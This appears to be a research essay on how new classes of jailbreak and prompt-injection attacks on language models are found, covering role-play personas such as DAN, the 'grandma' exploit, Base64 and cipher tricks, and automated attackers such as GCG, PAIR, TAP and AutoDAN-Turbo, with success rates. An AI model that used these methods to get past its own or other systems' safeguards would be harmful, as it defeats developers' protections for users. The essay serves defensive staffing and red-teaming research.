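# Who finds new kinds of attack on AI models, and how to staff the search

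## What a new attack class is and why finding one is hard

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, then trains it to follow instructions, and then to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. Many developers also add filters, separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns. Users have been getting past these safeguards since ChatGPT came out, and have shared their methods on social media. Users continue to find new faults after developers fix the ones they learn about.

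Computers now do much of the work of finding attacks on AI models. Given one input that gets past a safeguard, a program can write thousands like it, which a developer can use to fix the weakness. Inputs that work for a reason nobody had noticed are rarer. Anyone staffing a safety team needs to know who finds them, whether recruitment can help find more, and whether AI models will take over the search.

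### Terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines this more formally. A user wants an answer to a prompt P that the model refuses, submits a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the reply is on topic for P. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for many or all forbidden requests.

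A prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user's wishes. It is indirect when a third party plants the instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, and prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

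Other authors define prompt injection differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it by its mechanism, the joining of untrusted text to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote, so a user can carry out prompt injection too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly classified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks in a broader category, direct prompting attacks.

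Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by attacking it, so that someone can repair them. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for faults they report. An automated attacker is a program that searches for inputs that work as attacks. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for the particular defence it faces. Any attacker can practise on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

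The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts, or of target tasks, on which it works. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, points out that researchers disagree about what counts as working. Some check whether the reply contains a stock apology, and others ask a second language model to judge, so rates from different papers are often not comparable.

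An attack instance is one particular input. An attack class, or family, is the set of attacks that use the same weakness, and it can have millions of instances.

### A test for novelty

Take a role-play jailbreak, in which the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules. A program can change the character's name, the setting and the wording a thousand times over. Every version still depends on the model's readiness to stay in a part, so the thousand versions are one class. An attack opens a new class if it meets three conditions:

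1. It uses a weakness that known classes do not use.
2. It yields many instances, so that it is more than a lucky string.
3. Repairs that developers made for known classes do not stop it.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference between a class of attack and a single instance matters in practice. The researchers took six published attack strategies and assumed that a defender had seen one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input filter on the results. The success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6% on average. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions that the filter had never seen, such as attacks in Morse code where the training examples used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes. The researchers fixed those alterations in advance,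 so the experiment didn't test attackers who study the retrained filter and adapt to it. Even so, the result suggests that a class loses most of its usefulness to attackers once a defender has one example, though the defender can't apply this method until somebody finds that example.

A 2023 study by Wei and colleagues illustrates the third condition. Anthropic had apparently trained its model Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack the researchers tried on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of their test prompts against OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude refused even a harmless question framed as role-play. But other kinds of attack still worked, and at least one of them succeeded for each of the 32 harmful prompts in the test.

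Stacked attacks, which combine several techniques, are harder to classify. In the same study, three simple techniques worked against GPT-4 on 22%, 25% and 34% of the prompts when used singly, and on 56% when all three were combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. Such a stack meets the second and third conditions but not the first, because each part uses a weakness already on record. It is better to count it as a new arrangement of old classes, though a developer still has to repair it.

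Counting jailbreaks exaggerates the number of attack classes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, from Anthropic's bug bounty, expert red teamers at the British and American AI safety institutes, and academic papers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system that turns published attacks into runnable code, has to handle a fast-changing literature in which researchers often present an attack as a light variation on a prompt or program. Lin and colleagues sorted the known jailbreak approaches into only twelve sub-categories.

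The width of a class is partly a matter of choice. New classes appear all the time if each cipher counts as its own class, but there may have been none for years if everything that confuses safety training counts as one. The third condition gives a practical boundary by putting two attacks in the same class when a repair for one also stops the other. That boundary depends on the quality of the repair. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the performance of filters built from text patterns dropped much more on altered attacks than that of the retrained filter, so a developer who relied on patterns would face more "new" attacks than one who did not.

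### Two causes

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and much of the later literature builds on them.

They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. In prefix injection, the user asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal very rarely follows such an opening in the text the model learned from, so the model tends to comply. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting, and the success rate against GPT-4 dropped from 22% to 6%. A second technique, refusal suppression, forbids the words models usually use to refuse. It worked on 25% of the prompts, and on none when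 the researchers inverted the rules.

The second cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns many skills from its first, broad training, but safety training covers a much smaller range of inputs. GPT-4, for example, had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but had probably seen few examples of refusing a request written in it. An attack with both request and reply in Base64 worked on 34% of prompts against GPT-4 and 38% against Claude v1.3. It worked on only 3% against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was less vulnerable because it was less capable and mostly could not understand the request. Attacks that use rare languages or odd output formats exploit the same mismatch.

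The evidence for these causes is suggestive. The test used only 32 prompts, so the drop from 22% to 6% is from seven successes to two. The researchers had no access to the models' internals or training data, and they described their confirmation as indirect. NIST uses the two causes to sort jailbreaks written by hand, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are still not well enough understood.

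If the account is roughly right, it explains why new classes keep turning up and why they are hard to foresee. Any skill that safety training did not cover could open up a new class, and nobody has a full list of a model's skills, which grow in number with each generation. Theory helps to some extent. Wei and colleagues built most of their attacks from the two principles, and the best of these beat the popular jailbreaks then circulating online. But the principles only indicate what sort of gap to look for, and somebody still has to think of a specific one, such as Base64 encoding.

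### The loop that every attacker runs

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested human and automated attackers against the same defences. They describe all attackers as repeating four steps: propose candidate attacks, score them, select the best, and update the approach.

| Step | A person | A search program | A reinforcement-learning attacker | A gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Writes or edits a text, using disguise, role-play or a new framing | A language model rewrites earlier attempts | A language model writes a candidate, with five tries per session | Calculates which fragments of a string to swap |
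| Score | Reads the reply, or relies on an automatic check | A second model gives a number and comments | A scoring function rates the target's reply | Measures how likely the target is to comply |
| Select | Keeps the promising attempts | Keeps high scorers in a database | Singles out high-reward attempts | Keeps the best swaps |
| Update | Thinks again | Shows the best attempts to the rewriting model | Adjusts the attacking model's parameters | Puts the swaps in place and repeats |

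With automation, the last three steps take little human effort. Selecting and updating are largely bookkeeping, and software can score far more attempts than a person could. One well-known gradient method queries the target 512 times in each of 500 iterations, about 256,000 queries in total, to tune a string of 20 fragments. But automatic scoring can be wrong, because an attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for that reason.

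Machines also propose candidates in great numbers, so the supposed bottleneck is the source of the candidates rather than proposing as a whole. Lin and colleagues describe an automated attacker as a search with a space of possible inputs, a goal, and an operation for moving from one input to the next. A person normally chooses all three. A program that searches for strings to add to the end of a request will never find an attack that unfolds over a long conversation, because its space contains no such conversations. Eight of the twenty automated methods in the survey's table start from templates, which are attack prompts that somebody had already found in the wild. According to the survey, these methods scale well but "often lack diversity".

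A language model that rewrites prompts is less confined, since it could in principle write anything. In 2023, Wei and colleagues asked models to invent their own disguises for a request. Claude came up with Base64 again, and GPT-4 produced Spanish with symbols in place of letters. Both worked as disguises, but both belonged to an already known family.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) is a more recent case, an automated attacker that revises its own list of tactics as it runs. After one run over 24 pairings of attacking and target models, two of its eight most frequent tactics were ones its makers had not supplied. Judging by their names, "Progressive Context Anchoring" and "Incremental Context Framing", both resemble Crescendo, an older published attack that gradually steers a conversation toward a forbidden topic, so they may be new to the program but not to the field.

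Recognising a new class is hard too, which complicates the claim that scoring takes little effort. A score shows whether an attack worked, but not whether it worked for a new reason. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that the company Sangfor runs in production, where the two most common causes of a breach are new jailbreak techniques and harmful subjects that the filter was not trained on. Software can flag an unfamiliar subject by measuring how far a conversation lies from the training examples. According to the paper, automatic detection is unreliable for new techniques because they vary without limit, and defensive staff confirm each one.

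Nasr and colleagues observe that the best attacks in computer security have also come mainly from human ingenuity, except where a problem reduces to simple search, as password cracking does. With image classifiers, algorithms that needed little compute fooled the models far more reliably than any person could. It is unclear whether language models will resemble computer security or image classifiers in the long run. Nasr and colleagues proposed no fundamentally new attack, but they broke most of the defences they tried by carefully adapting existing ideas, so a company with weak defences has more to fear from old classes of attack than from new ones.

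### Three claims about the shortage

If the shortage is of proposals outside the space everyone is already searching, three claims about staffing seem plausible, though any of them could be false.

One hypothesis is that new attack classes come mostly from people outside machine learning, who do not share the field's assumptions about where to look. We can test this against the record of who first found each family, although that record favours people who publish. The collection of 28 jailbreaks is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since most came from experienced red teamers rather than academic papers, but a red teamer at a government institute is hardly an outsider.

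Recruitment can raise the rate at which new attack classes are discovered only if the number or variety of searchers is what limits it. A hundred recruits who all know the same tricks will mostly return more instances of the same classes, and a company that pays per jailbreak may not notice the repetition.

The last is that capable models will end the shortage, perhaps for attackers first. To do that, models would have to open new spaces of attacks, not just rewrite known attacks more fluently. Attackers might benefit sooner because they need only one working class and can run open-weight models with nobody watching. But defenders have full access to their own systems, and if the filter experiment is a fair guide, one example of a new class may be enough for them to block most of the attacks in it.

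## Online hobbyists and the first role-play jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of that day users had found several ways around its refusals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected them from Twitter in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Some users asked for forbidden material in the form of a story or a poem. Others asked the model to play a role, or told it that it was in a special mode for improving its filter. One user got ChatGPT to suggest ways past a chatbot's safeguards, including pretending to be an evil character in a play. Some attempts failed, such as a request for details to make a novel accurate. Mowshowitz also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. Within days people were calling the practice "jailbreaking", as Willison noted at the time.

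Fooling an image classifier takes technical skill, but anyone who could type could try to jailbreak ChatGPT and see immediately whether the attempt had worked.

### Two famous examples

The best-known persona, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, dates from the same December. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that its author, a 22-year-old student who gave only the name Walker, had been reading a Reddit forum where users showed one another how to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Walker, who studied electrical engineering, told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that the forum was full of deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot and that he wanted a neutral one. After about an hour and a half of testing, he had a prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character who didn't have to follow ChatGPT's usual rules.

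The prompt began to fail within days, and users suspected that OpenAI had intervened. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking the model to "pretend" was no longer enough. A user called SessionGloomy then posted DAN 5.0, which added a game where the character lost points for refusing and would cease to exist at zero. That version went viral. It added a threat to the persona, so it was a new arrangement of techniques rather than a new class of attack.

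In April 2023, a user tried the "grandma" jailbreak on Clyde, a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, asking it to play a dead grandmother who used to talk at bedtime about her work in a napalm factory. Clyde stayed in character and named ingredients, according to Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI*. Other users had a grandmother recite malware code, or put the napalm request into a script for the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Clyde refused one cartoon version until the user had the characters disapprove of what they were doing.

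### Why characters and stories worked

An instruction to stay in character brings a model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse, a problem Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. In a more recent account, a model first learns to continue text by every kind of speaker, and only later learns to play one character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly that later training keeps a model in the assistant character. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity over 1,200 answers per role. The roles differed mainly in how close this activity was to that of the default assistant.

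The researchers then altered that activity. The models took on other identities more readily when it was pushed away from the assistant, and persona-based jailbreaks worked less well when it was held within its normal range. They concluded that training steers a model towards the assistant but "only loosely tethers" it there. They also examined a version of one model from before assistant training. Its roles differed along nearly the same lines, so the characters probably come from the text it was first trained on. All three models are newer than the one Walker attacked, so the experiment shows how a persona attack can work but doesn't prove that DAN worked that way.

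Fiction is also hard to block because so many people want it for harmless reasons. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared jailbreak prompts with ordinary prompts and found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to requests for games and stories. A filter based on meaning will struggle to tell them apart. A developer can refuse role-play altogether, as Anthropic nearly did with Claude v1.3, but that also blocks the harmless uses.

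### Who the early jailbreakers were

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023; published in PLOS ONE in 2025) gives the fullest account of these people. The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They chose people for their activity, not for being hobbyists, and some interviewees worked on professional red teams.

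To protect the interviewees, the paper lists job titles without saying how many people held each one, so readers cannot count the outsiders exactly. About two-thirds of the 25 entries are jobs in software, security or research. Only three are clearly in other fields: an artist, a game designer (who may well have worked with software) and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Entries such as "analyst", "student" and "not working" could describe either insiders or outsiders, and no one is listed as a writer. Half of the 28 interviewees had a graduate degree, including eight with doctorates, and their employers included Microsoft and Google. The group is more mixed than a typical corporate security team, but it is weak evidence that outsiders do better than experts.

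Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, for fun. Many also mentioned curiosity or worry about the harm such systems might do, and some wanted work in the field or an audience online. Outside the professional teams, most spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, found the same playfulness that spring. SessionGloomy told Getahun that part of the aim was to see how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. Such rivalry rewards improving a famous trick at least as much as finding a new one.

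The interviewees said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that criminals would hardly have admitted to bad intentions, and people who keep their methods secret would not have shown up in a search of public discussions.

### What they tried

The researchers sorted what the interviewees described into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. One technique, using end-of-text markers, appears under two strategies.

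| Category | Strategies | Examples of techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing | Base64, very formal wording |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Distraction, asking for a little more each time |
| Possible worlds | Emulation; world building | An imaginary computer, a world with opposite morals |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; role-playing | Poetry, personas such as DAN |
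| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Regenerating the reply, asking the model for examples |

The list is broad for a practice a few weeks old. One interviewee already knew that Base64 could be used to get around restrictions, months before Wei and colleagues published their measurements of it. The strategies overlap, though. The researchers classify the grandmother story as distraction, but it is just as clearly role-play. The interviews predate that story, so the researchers must have added it later. They describe their findings as a snapshot and say that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models.

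"Alchemist mindset" is their term for experimenting without a theory of why anything works. Interviewees called prompts spells and models demons. One rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and preferred to think of a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. The same person thought the talk of magic kept people honest by discouraging them from believing they understood the models. Searching this way wastes effort, but its advantage over starting from theory is that nobody rules out an idea because it ought not to work.

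Their other phrase, "team effort", refers to informal borrowing. Interviewees altered one another's prompts and posted the results, taking care not to claim other people's ideas. One estimated that the active core was at most a dozen people on Twitter and compared their exchanges to improvised theatre, in which everyone plays with the same idea over and over. If that estimate is even roughly right, far fewer people invented jailbreaks than used them.

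Professionals also borrowed from hobbyists. A member of one company's red team recalled that the team had first tried an academic framework. For its next targets, it started over and built up a set of tricks the way Twitter users had been doing.

### How attacks spread and changed

Forum users collectively run the same loop as any other attacker. On JailbreakChat, a website active from early 2023, people uploaded prompts and logged-in users voted them up or down. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that the page listed the prompts with the most net votes first. Each visitor therefore started from what had already worked for others.

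To measure this sharing, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one. Only 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and soon adapted its methods from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

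The paper reports 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts rather than groups of people. The researchers found them by comparing texts character by character. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters averaged two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The eleven larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. In four of those eleven, "dan" is among the ten most characteristic words. Wording is a poor guide to the weakness an attack uses, so the 131 clusters probably represent far fewer classes of attack.

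The researchers tested five prompts from each of the eleven large clusters on 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. The success rate here is the share of attempts that produced a real answer.

| Test on GPT-3.5 | Average success | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak, March 2023 version | 41% | – |
| Large clusters, March 2023 version | 69% | 99.8% |
| Large clusters, June 2023 version | 67% | 99.7% |
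| Large clusters, November 2023 version | 10% | 48% |

The first figure is high because the model answered some supposedly forbidden questions, such as those about political lobbying, almost every time without a jailbreak. For questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the rate of answers from 5% to 52%. Prompts from the smaller clusters worked nearly as often as the famous ones. A sample of 129 succeeded 64% of the time on the March version, and 16 of them exceeded 95%.

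The collapse in November suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard against known jailbreaks. The new version refused even simple arithmetic when the question came inside one of the old prompts. But the safeguard was easy to evade. Random typing errors in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%, and three prompts from small clusters still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

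By 2025, jailbreaks posted online succeeded much less often. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 43% of first-seen jailbreaks to Discord. It measured success rates of 2.8% for attacks from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. Shen and colleagues used different models and tests, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) studied records of ordinary chatbot conversations, which can include attacks that people never post on forums. The users had not been told to attack anything. The researchers selected 16,854 queries that an automatic moderation tool had flagged and that drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, labelling known tactics and proposing new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by merging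 similar definitions.

These clusters are much narrower than attack classes. Newly documented ones include opening harmful text with a content warning and disguising it as humour. The total also depends heavily on the size of the sample. A better comparison, between two smaller sets, shows that people varied their attacks more than PAIR, a program in which a language model rewrites its own attacks. The 666 DAN-type prompts written by people contained 510 clusters of tactics, while 400 prompts from PAIR contained 162.

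That variety was useful for automated attacks. The researchers had a language model combine the tactics they had collected, and it broke GPT-4 on 80% of the test requests, against 79% for PAIR. When they asked for up to five different successful attacks on the same request within 30 tries, the average success rate was 60%, against 45% for PAIR.

### Whether hobbyists were the source

The idea behind DAN is older than ChatGPT. In 2022 Anthropic paid about 300 crowdworkers to attack its models and collected 38,961 attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that informal testing by Anthropic's own staff found successful types of attack that were missing from that collection. It gives the example of "roleplay attacks", in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. Anthropic's staff had therefore found and named this class of attack months before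 the first DAN post. The account is brief and gives no count of the staff's attempts, and someone outside the company may have had the same idea even earlier.

The crowdworkers' failure is as informative as the staff's success, because it shows that a few hundred people can miss a simple idea in tens of thousands of tries. Pay may be part of the reason. Some workers reused a template, which let them finish more tasks and earn more. Hobbyists had no quota and could see one another's results.

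They also had far more tries. If each independent attempt has a probability p of finding a new class of attack, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were one in 100,000, to take an illustrative figure, 39,000 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one success, and a million would be almost certain to. A crowd of that size could make most of the first discoveries even if each member were much worse at it than a laboratory's staff. People copy what they see, though, so the number of independent attempts is smaller than the total.

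Hobbyists don't need unusual talent to write jailbreaks that work. *Don't Listen To Me*, a 2024 study, had 92 participants of varied expertise write jailbreaks. According to a summary by Inie and colleagues, people without computing backgrounds succeeded, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

There is much stronger evidence that hobbyists varied and shared role-play jailbreaks than that they were the first to invent them. Walker built on other people's personas, and dozens of Reddit users then built on his. The records are too patchy to settle who came first. For example, the earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues found dates from 8 January 2023, weeks after Walker's post. Some users also hid their prompts. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked others not to post it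 publicly. A company that reads the forums can collect many variants cheaply, but it may be months late in finding the attacks that users most want to keep private.

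## Who first found each known family of attacks

In July 2023, a program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) produced jailbreaks that no person would have written. They looked like garbled scraps of code and prose, and they got chatbots to answer requests they normally refused. GCG is the best counterexample to the idea that people find every new kind of attack. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who made it, called the result "a new class of adversarial attacks" in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

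### How GCG searches

GCG leaves the user's request as it is and adds a string to the end, typically 20 tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The program scores each string by how likely it makes the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase that repeats the request. If x is the request plus the string, and y is the chosen opening, the program tries to minimize the loss

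L = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the opening in turn. With natural logarithms, an opening with a one-in-a-million chance has a loss of 13.8, and one with an even chance has a loss of 0.7. The loss doesn't measure whether the rest of the answer is harmful, so the researchers relied on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has begun. They made the opening repeat the request because a string could otherwise succeed by changing the subject to something harmless.

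Trying every string is impossible because Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. GCG instead improves one string step by step. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how each possible swap would change the loss. It then lists 256 promising replacements for each of the 20 positions, picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, calculates the exact loss for each and keeps the best. After 500 steps, it has queried the model 256,000 times. Gradients depend on a model's parameters, so GCG needs an open-weight model to develop the string.

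The strings also worked on models that GCG had never queried. The researchers tuned one string on four open-weight models and tried it with 388 harmful requests. It worked on 47% of them against GPT-3.5 and 29% against GPT-4, but only 2% against Claude 2. Asking the model to begin with the agreeable phrase, without the string, worked on 6% against GPT-3.5 and 13% against GPT-4. One of the researchers then reworded the requests that had still failed against GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them succeeded.

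### Who invented nonsense suffixes

*Jailbreak Foundry* divides an attack into a search strategy, which generates and selects candidates, and a carrier strategy, which packages the harmful request. This division helps assign credit for GCG. The researchers designed the search and decided that the carrier would be a string at the end of the request, and the program found the strings.

Most of the ideas in GCG were older. People writing jailbreaks by hand already asked models to begin with an agreeable phrase. GCG's search extends AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that chooses one position in advance and considers swaps only there, while GCG considers every position. That small change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% in tests where the goal was to make the open-weight model Vicuna output an exact harmful text. The idea of one string that works with any input was also older. Willison (2022),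 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, had linked to research on "universal adversarial triggers", sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen prediction whatever the rest of the input contains.

GCG made this kind of attack work reliably on safety-trained chatbots, which earlier researchers had tried and failed to do with automatic search. It seems fair to say that people invented this kind of attack and automatic search found the useful examples, which nobody could have found by hand.

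*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes RAILS, a later program that does not use gradients. It starts from random text, tries random swaps and keeps those that lower the loss. With the same number of tries and the same string length, its basic version did about as well as GCG against Llama 2, succeeding on 42% of requests, compared with GCG's 45%. The researchers then read the successful strings and identified six recurring strategies, including role-play (one string mentions a Swedish chef), imitation of computer code and misspelling.

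If their reading is right, a random search can, without using any examples, reach families of attack that people discovered. But all six strategies were already known, and people easily see familiar patterns in noise. RAILS also aims for the same agreeable opening to the model's reply as GCG does, and people came up with that target.

### Twelve families and their first records

Prompt injection shows how hard it can be to say who came first. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 ignored its directions because a text it was given to translate contained an instruction to do so. The next day Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an attack on databases. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3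 May, and OpenAI had confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble went public on 22 September, when the attack was already news. It had also written an academic paper on the attack. Willison's post links to it as "very recent", but he updated the post after publishing it, so it is unclear whether the paper or Goodside's examples appeared first.

Reviews of the academic literature are the best guides to later families. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists papers on very long prompts and on low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from. *ASTRA* (2025) lists papers from 2023 onwards that steer a model with examples. Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots* traces attacks that use text drawn as pictures to a 2024 paper. A paper can circulate before the year in its citation, and people may have used a technique before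 anyone wrote about it, so the true dates could be earlier.

| Family | First public record | Date | Finder | Idea from | Weakness used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | Anthropic's paper on red teaming | 2022 | Company staff | Person | The model stays in a character who has no rules |
| Prompt injection | Goodside's examples | September 2022 | Goodside (occupation not recorded); Preamble earlier, in private | Person | The model confuses the text it is processing with its instructions |
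| Stories and verse | Posts on ChatGPT's release day | November 2022 | ChatGPT users | Person | A forbidden request resembles harmless fiction |
| Ciphers and encodings | Interviews by Inie and colleagues | 2023 | Interviewee, job withheld | Person | The model can read formats that its safety training did not cover |
| Persuasion | Same interviews | 2023 | Interviewees, jobs withheld | Person | The model responds to arguments and pressure much as people do |
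| Gradual escalation | Same interviews | 2023 | Interviewees, jobs withheld | Person | Each request goes only slightly further than the last |
| Mass resampling | Same interviews, as regenerating a reply by hand | 2023 | Interviewees, jobs withheld | Person | Replies vary by chance, so a refusal may not recur |
| Agreeable openings | Study by Wei and colleagues | 2023 | Unclear: manual jailbreakers or researchers | Person | The model continues an answer that has begun to comply |
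| Nonsense suffixes | Zou and colleagues | July 2023 | Researchers | Machine, in a search that people designed | Strings unlike normal text make an agreeable opening likely |
| Planted examples, later "many-shot" prompting | Academic papers | 2023–24 | Researchers | Person | The model copies a pattern in its prompt |
| Low-resource languages | Academic paper | By 2024 | Researchers | Person | Safety training covers few languages |
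| Text drawn as pictures | Academic paper | 2024 | Researchers | Person | The model can work out a word that its safeguards miss |

People supplied the idea for eleven of the twelve families, but their occupations are harder to establish. Researchers first recorded four families, including nonsense suffixes, and company staff first recorded personas. Another four go back to interviews by Inie and colleagues, who concealed which interviewee held which job. None of the twelve can be traced to anyone known to work outside technology. However, the people who tried stories and verse on ChatGPT's first day could have had any job, so outsiders may have found some families.

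### How the count depends on the definition

If attacks are grouped into broader families, machines have found no new family. Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and Nurlanov and colleagues use the same two to explain their random strings. Lin and colleagues trace all the strategies in their survey to basic abilities of language models, and say that people found these strategies by trial and error. They treat automated search as a separate way of finding prompts.

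*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks into seven families by mechanism and puts those that rely mainly on machine-found strings under a separate label, "Automatic Attacks". Machines therefore account for none of the seven families, or one of eight categories if the separate label is counted.

Nonsense suffixes form their own class when attacks are grouped by the repair that stops them. Developers soon learned to block gibberish. Chao, Robey and colleagues tested a filter that rejects improbable text in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The filter cut the success rate of GCG's nonsense suffixes against Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but lowered the rate for readable jailbreaks only from 88% to 81%.

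Machines do best under the narrowest definition. *AutoDAN-Turbo* defines a strategy as any information that raises an attack's score when added to it, and by that definition its program found 73. Whether any of these is new in a stronger sense depends on how such programs work.

### What PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo found

The readable jailbreaks in the filter test came from PAIR, a program by Chao and colleagues in which one language model attacks another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacking model receives the result and writes another prompt. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel with up to three attempts in each, so it makes at most 90 queries, compared with 256,000 for GCG. Against Vicuna, it needed ten queries per success on average.

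PAIR is quick partly because its makers gave it strategies to try. They wrote three sets of instructions for the attacking model, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The role-play instructions accounted for 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks against Vicuna. In a separate test, removing the example attacks from the instructions lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%, and the resulting jailbreaks seemed less creative to the researchers. More attempts did not make up for this. Most successes came on the first or second try, and in conversations of more than 50 attempts the attacking model got stuck in a loop.

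*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, a program that improved on PAIR. In each round, the attacking model writes several variations of a prompt. Another model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the best of the rest become the starting points for the next round. TAP raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 78% to 94% with 60% fewer queries. Most of the gain in success came from writing several variations at once. With one variation per round, TAP succeeded on 48% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 84% for the full version. As in PAIR, the instructions describe the kinds of variation to try and explain why they might work, so TAP explores known kinds of attack more efficiently.

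AutoDAN-Turbo is the most ambitious of the three because it starts with no strategies and tries to discover them. Its attacking model first writes prompts for 50 harmful requests, with no restriction on strategy, and a scoring model rates the replies. Another model compares a low-scoring attempt with a higher-scoring one, describes what changed, and saves the description in a library under a name. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up what helped before. If nothing in the library has helped much, the program prompts the attacking model to come up with a new strategy.

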